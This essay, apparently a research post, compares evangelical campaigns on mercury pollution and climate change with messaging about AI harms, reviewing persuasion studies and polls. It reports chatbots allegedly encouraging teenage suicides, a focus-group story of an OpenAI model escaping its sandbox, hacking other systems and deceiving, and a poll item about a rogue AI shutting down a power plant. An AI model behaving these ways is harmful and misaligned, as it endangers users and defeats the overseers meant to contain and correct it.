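| Republicans on the list | 4 | 1 |
| Other Republicans | 1 | 40 |
| Democrats on the list | 3 | 0 |
| Other Democrats and independents | 45 | 5 |

If the four Republicans in the first row had switched sides, Inhofe would have won 50 to 49, although President Obama could still have vetoed the resolution. But the EEN's $250,000 may have had less influence than that margin suggests, because the EEN chose its targets and most of them had other reasons to vote as they did.

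The three Democrats were supporting a rule from their own party's administration. Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe, the Republicans from Maine, usually voted for abortion rights, so an appeal to the unborn is unlikely to have decided their votes.

Lamar Alexander of Tennessee is the best-documented case. The Chattanooga Times Free Press article *U.S. Sen. Lamar Alexander defends EPA power plants air quality rule* shows him defending a different EPA rule in November 2011, before the television campaign, and joking about the "Great Smoggy Mountains". He explained his mercury vote to the newspaper by talking about asthma in Tennessee's cities. He had also told the newspaper that the state's main power company was already committed to the new standards and that Tennesseans shouldn't suffer because of other states' dirty air. His opponents spent $400,000 on television ads against the rule in Tennessee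 alone, more than the EEN spent in the whole country, and those ads didn't change his position either.

Mark Pryor of Arkansas and Alexander proposed a compromise that would give utilities more time to install the equipment (Inside Hot Springs Village, *Pryor will vote against erasing clean air rules*, 2012). Inhofe, in *President's War On Coal* (2012), called this "a cover bill", meaning one that let senators keep the rule while appearing to help the coal industry.

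Pryor's Republican colleague from Arkansas, John Boozman, had a perfect anti-abortion voting record, so the frame should have appealed to him. He voted to cancel the rule anyway, and his office cited the price of electricity. Republican senators from Ohio, Pennsylvania and Arizona, where the network's radio ads had run, voted the same way. That leaves Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire as the senator most likely to have changed her vote because of the ads, but only by elimination. Her state lies downwind of other states' coal plants, which could also explain her vote.

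A fair test would compare senators who faced the ads with similar ones who didn't, but there were too few persuadable Republicans to do that. The campaign may have helped by giving senators who already leaned toward supporting the rule a religious defense against conservative critics at home. That's plausible for Alexander, but nobody has shown it.

The rule remained in force after the vote. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered costs, and the agency did so the next year. When the Trump administration moved to withdraw the legal finding behind the rule, the EEN collected over 145,000 comments opposing the move, more than 94,000 of them from states that Trump had won. Utilities also objected because they had already paid for the equipment. By then, mercury emissions from power plants had fallen 85%, according to Hescox's testimony. The EPA withdrew the finding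 in 2020 but left the limits in force. The Biden administration restored the finding in 2023 and tightened some limits in 2024. In Trump's second term the EPA set out to undo the 2024 changes, so the dispute is now more about those changes than the original limits.

### The fight over the word "pro-life"

On the morning of Hescox's testimony in 2012, more than 30 leaders published a statement against his campaign. Juicy Ecumenism's *Protecting the Unborn and the Pro-Life Movement from a Misleading Environmentalist Tactic* (2012) gives the text and the signers, who include Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council, Marjorie Dannenfelser of the Susan B. Anthony List, which campaigns for anti-abortion candidates, and two vice presidents of Focus on the Family. Calvin Beisner's Cornwall Alliance organized the statement, and Richard Land and Barrett Duke also signed it, so the opposition included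 some of the same people who had fought the ECI.

The signers gave two tests for a pro-life issue. It must be a matter of life and death, and somebody must intend to kill an innocent person. Abortion, euthanasia and embryonic stem cell research pass, in their view. Mercury pollution fails both tests, because it harms children without killing them and no power company wants to hurt anyone. The signers said that people who cared about pollution should weigh costs against benefits and not call it a pro-life issue.

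They also complained that the ads could mislead voters. The ads thanked senators who supported abortion rights and rebuked Representative Bob Latta of Ohio, who had a perfect anti-abortion record, so voters might conclude that the senators were pro-life and Latta wasn't. At the hearing, Representative John Shimkus of Illinois read from the statement and told Hescox that he was "masquerading for an environmental cause". The quotation comes from a critic's account, Juicy Ecumenism's *Green Evangelicals ‘Masquerade’ New EPA Rule as ‘Pro-Life’* (2012).

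Hescox replied a month later that anything keeping a child from the abundant life God intended is a pro-life concern. He quoted a statement from a Focus on the Family video that all life has dignity from the first cell to the last breath, and asked how the group could then object. He also called it unconscionable to put a dollar limit on protecting life. This was awkward because his own testimony had relied on the EPA's estimate of costs and benefits.

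Some evangelicals took a position in between. In Christianity Today's *Is Mercury Pollution’s Effect on Newborns a Pro-Life Issue?*, Galen Carey of the NAE agreed that being pro-life takes more than opposing abortion, but added that politicians who favor abortion on demand can't call themselves pro-life, whatever else they support. He thereby conceded the critics' best point, which was about the ads rather than mercury.

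The campaign does worse than the rule on the life-and-death test. The EPA expected the rule to prevent up to 11,000 premature deaths a year, but Julie Goodman, a toxicologist testifying at the same hearing, said that most of its benefits came from cutting fine soot, not mercury. The EEN had built its ads around mercury, which harms the unborn, rather than soot, which caused the deaths. Campaigners later filled this gap with an NAE article that links dirty air to stillbirth and newborn deaths. But pollution will never pass the test of intent, which Beisner was still using against the EEN's climate work in 2024.

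The term "pro-life" seems to have caused much of the trouble. The ads applied it to the rule, while the interfaith letter, the bishops' announcement and the statement on the NAE's website all talk about protecting babies without using the term in their text. Campaigners could apparently have emphasized the harm to babies without the label, and avoided an argument with the leading anti-abortion groups about who owned it. But the Christian Post's *Evangelical Environmentalists Undermine Pro-Life Movement, Again* complains that within about two years the EEN was applying the term to global warming as well. A decade after that, Inside Climate News' *‘Womb to Tomb’* found that the combination still occupied "a relatively small niche".

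### One baby in six

Nearly everyone in the campaign repeated the statistic that one in six American babies is born with harmful levels of mercury. It came from Kathryn Mahaffey, who had been the EPA's top mercury scientist. She used blood samples from a national health survey of 1999 and 2000 and allowed for cord blood containing more mercury than the mother's blood, so a child could be over the limit even if the mother was under it.

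The limit was the EPA's "reference dose", which corresponds to 5.8 parts per billion of mercury in blood. The agency set it well below the levels at which researchers had measured damage, to leave a margin of safety. A baby above the limit has lost some of that margin and may or may not be harmed. Mahaffey's figure therefore measures how many babies were over a cautious limit around 2000. In 2012 the religious leaders told senators that one in six babies "now" had harmful levels, and in 2019 Hescox described these levels as high enough to cause irreversible brain damage.

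Beisner replied in Baptist Press that the true share above the limit was about 1 in 1,000 and that nobody had detected harm below 85 parts per billion. His figures came from a publication by his own alliance and seem less reliable than those he disputed. The American Academy of Pediatrics supported the rule, and a medical review that Hescox quoted found no known safe level of exposure. Beisner also predicted that higher electricity prices would cause 2,500 to 4,250 extra deaths a year. He assumed that the rule would cost $42.5 billion a year, more than four times the EPA's estimate.

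The danger from mercury was real, but the campaign exaggerated the number of children affected, which gave critics something to attack other than the mercury. By 2020 Hescox was citing at least 200,000 affected children a year, or roughly one birth in twenty, which would still have been a good reason for the rule.

### Chatbots and children

Mercury's harm could be shown statistically, but no mother could prove that a particular power plant had lowered her son's IQ by five points, which is partly why Hescox told stories about fishermen. Campaigners against AI chatbots can name individual victims.

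Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming romantically obsessed with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, which ran the chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and the company denied responsibility. That September, Garcia and Adam's father testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Hescox had no witnesses like these parents, who could speak about their own sons and about written records of the chatbot conversations.

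*How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) describes how quickly religious leaders took up the cause. Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches in Rome, has counseled Garcia and lectures on the dangers of AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or lovers. He isn't against chatbots in general and advises one that answers questions about Catholicism. Michael Grayston, a pastor in Texas, worries that a teenager in a crisis will turn to an AI friend because it's easier than telling a real one, and will end up more alone. The NAE joined a coalition that urged the House to rein in chatbots.

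Hawley introduced a bill on AI companions in October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would bar companies from offering companions to minors and require them to check users' ages and have their chatbots disclose that they aren't human. It would also create criminal penalties for offering chatbots that draw minors into sexual conversations or encourage suicide. Chow reports that a working group from a network of religious leaders and policy writers helped shape the final text. That is a more direct role than the EEN had on mercury, where the EPA wrote the rule and the churches defended it.

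The cause also avoids most of the 2012 dispute. A suicide passes the critics' first test because it is plainly a matter of life and death. It fails the second because no company intends its customers to die. But supporters don't need to call Hawley's bill pro-life to explain it, since parents of any politics can see why a 14-year-old shouldn't have an AI girlfriend.

The weak point is proving causation, since a suicide usually has several causes and a company's lawyers will look for the others. Two deaths also don't show how common the harm is, and campaigners will be tempted to find a number like one in six for that. They would do better to stick to the cases and the conversations.

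A larger limit, for anyone worried about loss of control, is that age checks would do nothing to help people correct or stop a superintelligence. Campaigns to protect children focus on victims the audience already defends, but so far they address only present harms. Tests of messages about children are relevant to whether parents who start by worrying about chatbots go on to worry about AI's other risks.

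### Injury in the womb

AI has no close counterpart to mercury's harm to the unborn. The closest link is that data centers use a lot of electricity, and coal plants that supply it release mercury, which can reach a fetus through fish the mother eats. A campaigner could honestly point this out, but the argument is about power plants. A data center that ran on nuclear power would avoid these emissions and could still train the same AI.

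Another candidate is the use of AI in some fertility clinics to help choose which embryos to implant. Embryos that aren't chosen may be frozen or discarded. Someone who believes that life begins at conception may see discarding them as deliberate killing, which would pass both of the 2012 tests. But the objection is to discarding embryos, and it would be just as strong if a doctor chose them using a microscope.

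Arguments about loss of control involve the unborn only in the extreme case, where AI kills everyone. About 130 million babies are born each year, so roughly 100 million children are in the womb at any moment, and they would die too. This is a sound pro-life claim, at least about the size of the harm, but it adds surprisingly little to the argument. Campaigners used the mercury ads to ask adults to protect someone weaker than themselves, at a cost of a few dollars a month. Listeners who believe that AI might kill everyone already have their own lives and their children's lives to think about, and mentioning the unborn won't convince those who don't believe it.

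### Children who will never be born

Some people who worry about extinction also use an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that killing everyone would be far worse than killing nearly everyone because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Presenting this to an anti-abortion audience as a plea for the children who will never be born would be a mistake, because the unborn children that audience wants to protect have already been conceived, unlike the future people in Parfit's argument.

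The evangelical mercury statement gives equal value to "each person conceived". On this view, a fetus matters because it is already a person, whereas a child who is never conceived doesn't exist to be protected. If never existing were an injury, every couple who stopped at two children would be injuring a third. Most evangelicals accept contraception and would reject that conclusion. Catholic teaching does oppose contraception, but because of what it does to the sexual act, not because it wrongs children who are never conceived.

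The argument could even do damage. Defenders of abortion often say that a fetus is only a potential person, and the anti-abortion movement has spent decades insisting that it is an actual one. A speaker who groups the unborn with people who were never conceived blurs the distinction her audience most wants to keep. Leaders who objected to calling mercury a pro-life issue, even though it affected actual fetuses, would have a much stronger objection here.

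Christians do have ways to talk about the future that avoid this problem. Bishop Blaire wanted clean air "for future generations", and the NAE's article on air pollution cites Proverbs 13:22, about leaving an inheritance to one's children's children. Both are about what kind of world grandchildren will get, on the assumption that there will be grandchildren. This language fits extinction only partly, since there would be no heirs. It works better for a gradual loss of control, during which people would go on having families, but their grandchildren would inherit a world they could no longer correct.

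## Harm to the poor and to workers

The ECI's signers warned in 2006 that climate change would hit the poor hardest, and evangelical campaigners still make that argument. The argument avoids the fight over the word "pro-life", because hardly anyone in the churches disputes that Christians should care for the poor. But opponents of carbon limits also claim to defend the poor, and researchers have barely tested whether the argument moves conservative Christians. It fits some present harms of AI fairly well but is a poor fit for the risk of losing control of AI.

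### The argument from the poor

The people who did least to cause global warming suffer most from it. The average Malawian emits less than a hundredth as much carbon dioxide as the average American, but a Malawian farmer who loses a harvest to drought may have no savings or insurance to fall back on. Christians owe the poor particular care. An American Christian therefore loves her neighbor by helping to cut emissions, and if she refuses to help, she is letting the farmer suffer for the sake of her comfort.

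The argument depends heavily on who caused the warming. Helping the farmer would be generous if the drought were nobody's fault, but if Americans helped to cause it, cutting emissions is closer to ceasing to harm him, which is a stricter duty.

In her 2019 Cambridge talk *Christians, Climate and Our Culture*, Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical climate scientist at Texas Tech University, called climate change "profoundly unjust" because it worsens hunger and poverty and does the most damage to the people Christians are supposed to love.

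Evangelical relief agencies make the same case. World Relief, the NAE's humanitarian arm, helped produce the NAE's 2022 climate report, which cites Jesus's command to love one's neighbor and the instruction in Deuteronomy to give generously. According to Christianity Today, the NAE's president told a reporter that the report deliberately included stories of affected communities, many with ties to churches or evangelical organizations. This approach is sensible because the agencies' supporters already send money to communities like these and don't need to be persuaded that the people there matter.

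*Protecting God's Creation* (2019), an article from the Christian development agency Plant With Purpose, calls creation care a matter of justice because environmental damage disproportionately harms the poor. It then invites readers to give $22 to the agency's own work. Donating is much easier than supporting a carbon limit, and a reader could accept the whole argument and give the money without considering climate policy any further.

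### What the experiments tested

Researchers can test a message by randomly assigning people to read different texts and comparing their answers. This provides the comparison group that real campaigns lack, but reading one article in a survey is very different from hearing sermons for years.

*A Social Identity Approach to Engaging Christians* (Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2019) reports the most encouraging results for creation care. In two experiments with 1,620 people, Christian Americans who read a message about stewardship showed statistically significant increases in pro-environmental beliefs and beliefs about climate change. The second experiment repeated the first under a plan registered in advance, so the result is less likely to be a fluke. Readers became more likely to see environmental protection as a moral and religious issue, and to think that other Christians cared about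 it. That last change matters because churchgoers tend to assume that leaders who are silent on the issue don't believe in it.

But the message was about God's creation. The same researchers surveyed 2,544 people about their reasons for wanting to reduce global warming. Protecting God's creation was chosen by 19% of Christians and 6% of everyone else, and both groups most often chose a better life for their children and grandchildren. The survey didn't include care for the poor, according to Plant With Purpose.

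A less favorable experiment suggests that stewardship messages are fragile. In *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016) gave 1,591 Americans one of ten invented news articles. The articles argued for climate action on grounds of Christian stewardship, public health, national security or economic opportunity, or used none of these frames, and each version appeared with and without a message denying climate change. The four frames had little or no effect on beliefs about climate change, but the denial message lowered belief in it, especially among conservatives. The participants were less religious and more liberal than Americans overall, so this is a poor test of how churchgoers respond to stewardship. But including the denial message made the experiment more realistic, because evangelicals who heard the ECI's case usually heard Calvin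 Beisner's opposing case too.

The argument from the poor, such as a plea for the victims of drought, may also be the wrong way to persuade conservatives. Some psychologists hold that liberals respond more to appeals about harm and care, while conservatives respond more to appeals about loyalty, authority and purity. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) recruited 308 people through Craigslist and gave each of them one of three texts. One described the harm people do to nature, another described nature as polluted and in need of cleansing, and the third was a history of neckties. The harm text did not make conservatives more pro-environmental. Conservatives who read the purity text scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes than those who read the harm text, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. They also expressed more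 belief in global warming.

This is weaker evidence against the argument from the poor than it looks. The harm text presented the environment as the victim, with pictures of tree stumps and a dead coral reef, so the study didn't test whether conservatives would respond to a hungry family. Its estimate for conservatives also described people barely right of center. The sample averaged 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), and the researchers estimated conservatives' views at one standard deviation above that, or about 4.4.

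Later studies haven't settled the matter. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025), a study of 699 Turkish speakers, partly reproduced the purity result. A related American study presented environmental protection in terms of conservative values such as patriotism. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an online record of attempts to repeat that study, lists one failed attempt, in 2026, and no others.

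The largest test is *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which tried the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and they worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans. According to ScienceUpFirst's piece of the same title, a message about the purity of American land was among the better ones. So appeals to purity probably do help a little, but not because they work especially well on conservatives.

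Conservatives also seem to value care. In three experiments with 3,455 people, *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) found that most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. Messages that matched a person's own top value modestly increased concern and support for climate policy. Messages based on a wrong guess about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

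A person can value compassion highly and still not extend it to strangers abroad. McCright and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hart and Nisbet that compared local victims of climate change with distant and less similar ones. Reading about the distant victims made Republicans less willing to support climate policy. *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* (Singh and Swanson, 2017) tested messages about human rights, national security and the environment, and found signs that they could lead Republicans to rate climate policy as less important. These results suggest that the example of the Malawian farmer may fail with Republicans, though neither study tested such an example in a Christian message.

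The closest thing to a Christian version is *Jesus was a Refugee* (DeMora, Merolla and colleagues, 2024), a study in which white evangelical Republicans saw a message about Christian care for vulnerable strangers. The message made them warmer toward refugees and more willing to admit them, against their party's position. It worked better on people with a stronger evangelical identity, and strong Republicans were no more resistant than weak ones. But it did not raise support for giving government benefits to refugees already in the country. This may be because benefits cost money, as climate policy does.

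None of these experiments tested whether care for the poor moves conservative Christians on climate change. Someone could test this cheaply by giving some white evangelicals an article about drought and love of neighbor, others an article about stewardship, and the rest a neutral article. Half the readers would also get the reply about energy prices.

Changing behavior looks even harder. No message in the study by Voelkel and colleagues increased donations to environmental causes. In a laboratory experiment at Duke, Zhao (2024) reminded religious participants of their faith and found no significant effect on their donations to climate charities or to charity in general.

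### When restraint hurts the poor

The ECI's opponents appealed to the same duty to argue that carbon limits are themselves unjust, because they raise energy prices and so hurt the poor. McCammack finds that evangelicals disagree about the economics and science of climate policy, as secular people do, and also about Scripture. Scripture can't settle whether carbon limits hurt the poor, because it commands care for the poor but doesn't address energy prices.

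The objection is strong against some climate policies and weak against others. A government that taxes carbon can return the money in equal shares. This would leave most poor American households better off, because richer households burn more fuel, but poor households would have to trust the government to send the checks. The objection is harder to answer for poor countries. Coal powered much of the growth that lifted hundreds of millions of Chinese people out of poverty, and a lender that refuses to finance a gas plant where most homes have no electricity does real harm while preventing very little carbon pollution. But the ECI asked for a limit on American emissions, which would not have restricted what Malawi could build.

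Poor churchgoers may need persuading too. Nautilus' *How to Get Evangelicals to Care About Climate Change* advises scientists to talk about caring for people, and notes that members of poorer congregations are especially likely to consider other needs more pressing.

Opponents of slowing AI can use the same argument. If AI speeds up medicine and economic growth, a delay does the most harm to the people who are sickest and poorest now. Software that can diagnose an illness would help more in a village with no doctor than in Boston. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them small children in Africa, and a campaigner who wants to slow AI should be able to explain why people at risk from the disease must wait longer for better medicine.

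One answer is that most of these children could be saved with bed nets and effective drugs that already exist, but money and delivery fall short. A rule against building more powerful systems also wouldn't affect existing medical software. This answer is only partly convincing, because the most capable general systems also do scientific research, so slowing them would probably delay some cures.

Another answer is to compare the lives a pause might save with the lives that might be lost because of it. Suppose a one-year pause delayed a cure for malaria by a year and 600,000 people died as a result. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 14,000. If AI could prevent every death, a year's delay would lead to roughly 60 million deaths, and the pause would have to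 lower the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. The main disagreement is over whether a pause would reduce the danger that much, or at all.

The objection hardly applies to rules about present harms. For example, requiring chatbot companies to check their users' ages does not delay treatment for children with malaria.

### Displaced workers

Religious critics of AI mention workers who lose their jobs to it more often than any other victims except children. These workers aren't always poor. A copywriter in Chicago who loses her job deserves help, but she is still rich by Malawian standards.

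The Catholic argument about work also applies to workers who aren't poor. Father Michael Baggot, the priest who counseled Megan Garcia, told Chow that labor matters for more than what it produces, because of "the process of interior growth and community ties that it fosters". A carpenter who makes a table also becomes more patient and skilled, and gets to know the people he works with and for. If a machine takes over his work and the government sends him a check equal to his wage, he keeps his income but loses those other benefits. Baggot therefore thinks it isn't enough to "throw money" at displaced workers and tell them to get out of the way. Popes have taught something similar about labor for more than a century.

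One reply to Baggot is that a lot of work does nothing for anyone's interior growth. People who sort garbage or answer angry phone calls might grow more if they had the money to stop, and retired people often find community in their families and churches. Baggot's argument is more convincing as a warning about the transition. Someone who is laid off at 50 tends to lose colleagues, routine and standing at once, and a check doesn't replace them. That's a good reason to slow the change and protect the better jobs, but not to preserve every job.

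Elon Musk has predicted that AI will make work "optional". Baggot's objection still stands even if he is right and the systems do exactly what people tell them, which is an unusual advantage for campaigners.

For the same reason, it isn't an argument about loss of control, though the two are connected. Workers can strike because somebody needs their labor. If nobody does, they lose one way to influence companies and governments, which resembles a gradual loss of control. Evangelical leaders raised both worries in a May 2025 open letter to President Trump, which Chow describes as a warning about out-of-control AI and the automation of human labor.

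### Data workers and countries without a say

The people who most resemble the poor in the climate argument work for the AI industry. Before companies train or release a model, they need people to label examples and screen out vile material, and they often hire these workers in poor countries. In 2021 OpenAI used a contractor whose workers in Kenya took home about $2 an hour or less for labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Christians who buy fair-trade coffee would understand the objection that these workers bear a burden so that richer people can have a more pleasant product.

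But the remedy for these workers is better pay and counseling. Slowing AI down would not help them and might put them out of work. Their treatment gives churches a good reason to criticize how companies build AI, but it is not evidence that people will lose control of the technology.

Countries with no say in how AI is built are a better match for the risk of losing control of it. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, are building the most advanced systems. If those systems escape control, people in Malawi will suffer the consequences, though they had no vote on the risk and own almost no shares in the companies. Some clergy already feel something similar about their own communities. Nina Lutz, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, interviewed 40 faith leaders about technology and told Chow that many were worried by the rush to build AI and felt that religious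 and other communities were being left behind.

This keeps half of the climate argument. The Malawian did as little to cause the danger from AI as he did to warm the planet, and he stands to gain less from AI than an American shareholder does. It is wrong to gamble with someone's life without asking him, even if the gambler also risks his own. But this objection is about consent, so it applies equally to people in rich countries who weren't asked.

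### Rich and poor alike

The other half of the climate argument, that the poor suffer most, fails for extinction. Rich people can protect themselves from a good deal of warming with air conditioning, sea walls and insurance, or by moving. They can't buy their way out of an event that kills everyone. (A partial loss of control might be different, since poor countries would have fewer means of protecting themselves, but nobody knows enough about such an event to say who would suffer first.)

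Without that asymmetry, concern for the poor can be a reason to oppose restraint. A pause in AI development would protect everyone from extinction, but the delay in finding cures would mainly hurt the poor. A campaigner can correctly answer that the poor have as much to lose as anyone, but that argument rests on the size of the danger rather than on poverty.

The size of the danger may also be a weaker motive for Christians than for other people. In the survey by Goldberg and colleagues, Christians were 12 percentage points less likely than others to cite preventing the destruction of most life on the planet as a reason to reduce global warming. The question was about climate change, so the result is only weak evidence about AI. Still, the Pacific church leader's question at the Dubai summit, which contrasted islanders' lives with Americans' comfort, would be much less persuasive about a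 danger that would kill Americans too.

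## Whether concern about present harms extends to loss of control

Messages about children and jobs move people more than messages about extinction do. But many AI safety advocates, who work to prevent an AI catastrophe, worry most about loss of control. Some of them hope to build on concern about present harms. A mother who is angry about a chatbot might come to fear superintelligence, or at least support laws that guard against both. There is little evidence that anger about present harms leads to fear of superintelligence. It is more plausible that it leads to support for such laws, but that depends on what the laws require.

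### The Seismic message test

The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which here means the risk that AI wipes out humanity. Existential risk is the theme closest to loss of control, though people could lose control of AI and survive.

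The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each person therefore saw each message about 3.3 times and each theme about 10 times. Any two messages appeared together only about 0.6 times per person, but roughly 625 times across the whole sample, which is enough for a fairly steady ranking.

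In the simplest scoring method, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so one that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score 700 divided by 3,500, or 0.2. A message that people picked as best and worst equally often would score zero.

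Messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also did well, and about equally so. Messages about weapons scored modestly. Mental health did poorly, mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

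Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth goes, and have never experienced anything like an AI takeover. They concede that they took these explanations from research on other subjects and haven't tested them on AI. The ranking itself is more convincing than the explanations, because the researchers say that warnings of extinction did move them, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

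### From a ranking to a signature

Because the survey made people choose between messages, it ranks the 18 messages only against each other. Jobs came first and existential risk came last, but the order would have been the same whether all of the messages would persuade people to call Congress or none would persuade anyone to act. The survey was meant to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition, but it didn't record whether anyone signed one.

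Seismic's focus groups give some reason for doubt about the winner. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw their own risk of losing one as a political issue. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

A larger experiment did offer people a petition to sign. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician who predicted that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. They were 6.7 percentage points more likely than people who read nothing to want politicians to intervene, but no more willing to sign a petition. Across the whole experiment, about 43% of people said they would sign one, but about 3% did. The link came only at the end of the survey, which probably put some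 people off. The effect on policy views had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later.

One-line messages may also put existential risk at a disadvantage, because it takes more explaining than a child's suicide does. In a small pilot study, Wilson had people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Participants reported these changes themselves, and some may have felt they ought to report a change after reading about a danger.

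It isn't clear how churchgoers would respond to these messages. Trippenbach and colleagues weighted their sample by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote, but neither they nor Battiston and colleagues give results by religion. The closest evidence is that the messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, two groups that include many white evangelicals. A pastor who followed the overall ranking and talked only about jobs might miss a subject his congregation would respond to.

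### Whether one worry leads to another

Critics who focus on AI's present harms have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

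The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but had no consistent effect on worry about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That would be a sign of distraction, but the result was borderline and the third experiment didn't reproduce it. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

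The gateway argument depends on the opposite effect, that reading about present harms raises concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment can test this because some participants read only about present harms. They plot that group's ratings but don't report an estimate of the effect. Their data are public, so another researcher could estimate it fairly quickly.

In the experiments, answers about the two kinds of risk formed separate clusters. Someone who rates AI high on bias will probably also rate it high on misinformation, but her rating for bias is a weaker predictor of her views on extinction. This counts somewhat against the gateway idea, because it suggests that people don't have a single level of worry about AI that any bad news raises. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the same experiments for the view that worries about AI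 usually reinforce each other. That goes further than the results do, because people can hold two worries without either one increasing the other.

Internet searches offer slight evidence on the other side. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at worldwide Google searches from 2021 to 2025 and found that almost nobody searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when newspapers covered Adam Raine's suicide. Searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly at the same time. Perhaps some people who read about Raine then wondered what else AI might do. But search totals can't show whether the same people made both searches, and publicity was also building for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction published that September.

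### The escaped model

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the most direct test of whether concern about present harms extends to loss of control. In July and August 2026, the firm ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened to it. Engagious expected a script to work best if it began with present harms, used the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then asked for regulation.

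In the first round, the script supported the part about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The conservatives had already heard about jobs, children and data centers, so concern about present harms evidently wasn't enough to convince them of the larger danger.

In the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a story about an OpenAI model that had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then hacked others and engaged in deception. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it and many were horrified. They stopped treating the future risks as scaremongering, and conservatives grudgingly accepted some government regulation.

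This is encouraging for campaigners, though the evidence is thin. Engagious gives no number of participants, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood. It also never tested the escape story without describing present harms first. The story alone may have raised concern about loss of control, in which case the opening about jobs and children could be useful for holding attention but unnecessary for raising that concern.

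Creation care campaigners always had actual cases to cite when they spoke about mercury. Because of the incident, a speaker on loss of control can now describe an actual system that got out instead of a prediction. The incident is still small compared with the event she is warning about, and she shouldn't imply otherwise.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Those years included the deaths of Raine and Sewell Setzer and a lot of news about jobs. If present harms automatically led people to fear extinction, conservatives' concern should have risen too, unless something else was pushing it down.

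### Support without belief

Conservatives may support controls on AI even if they do not fear extinction. In the first round of focus groups, participants backed all six policies that Engagious presented, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests for dangerous systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch".

Polls suggest the same. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That gap is far smaller than the one YouGov found between liberals and conservatives on extinction. The institute campaigns on this issue, and people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, so real support is probably lower.

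Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked voters more evenly about specific harms. They work with the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes letting federal law override state AI laws. In their survey of almost 6,200 Americans, 70% of voters nationally wanted major penalties for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted them if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Since these figures add up to 139%, at least 39% of voters must favor both, and the true overlap is probably much larger. So a parent who wants to punish a chatbot company would need little persuasion to support punishing a company that loses control of a system. But after a power cut, the company can still be fined and its customers compensated, which would be impossible after human extinction.

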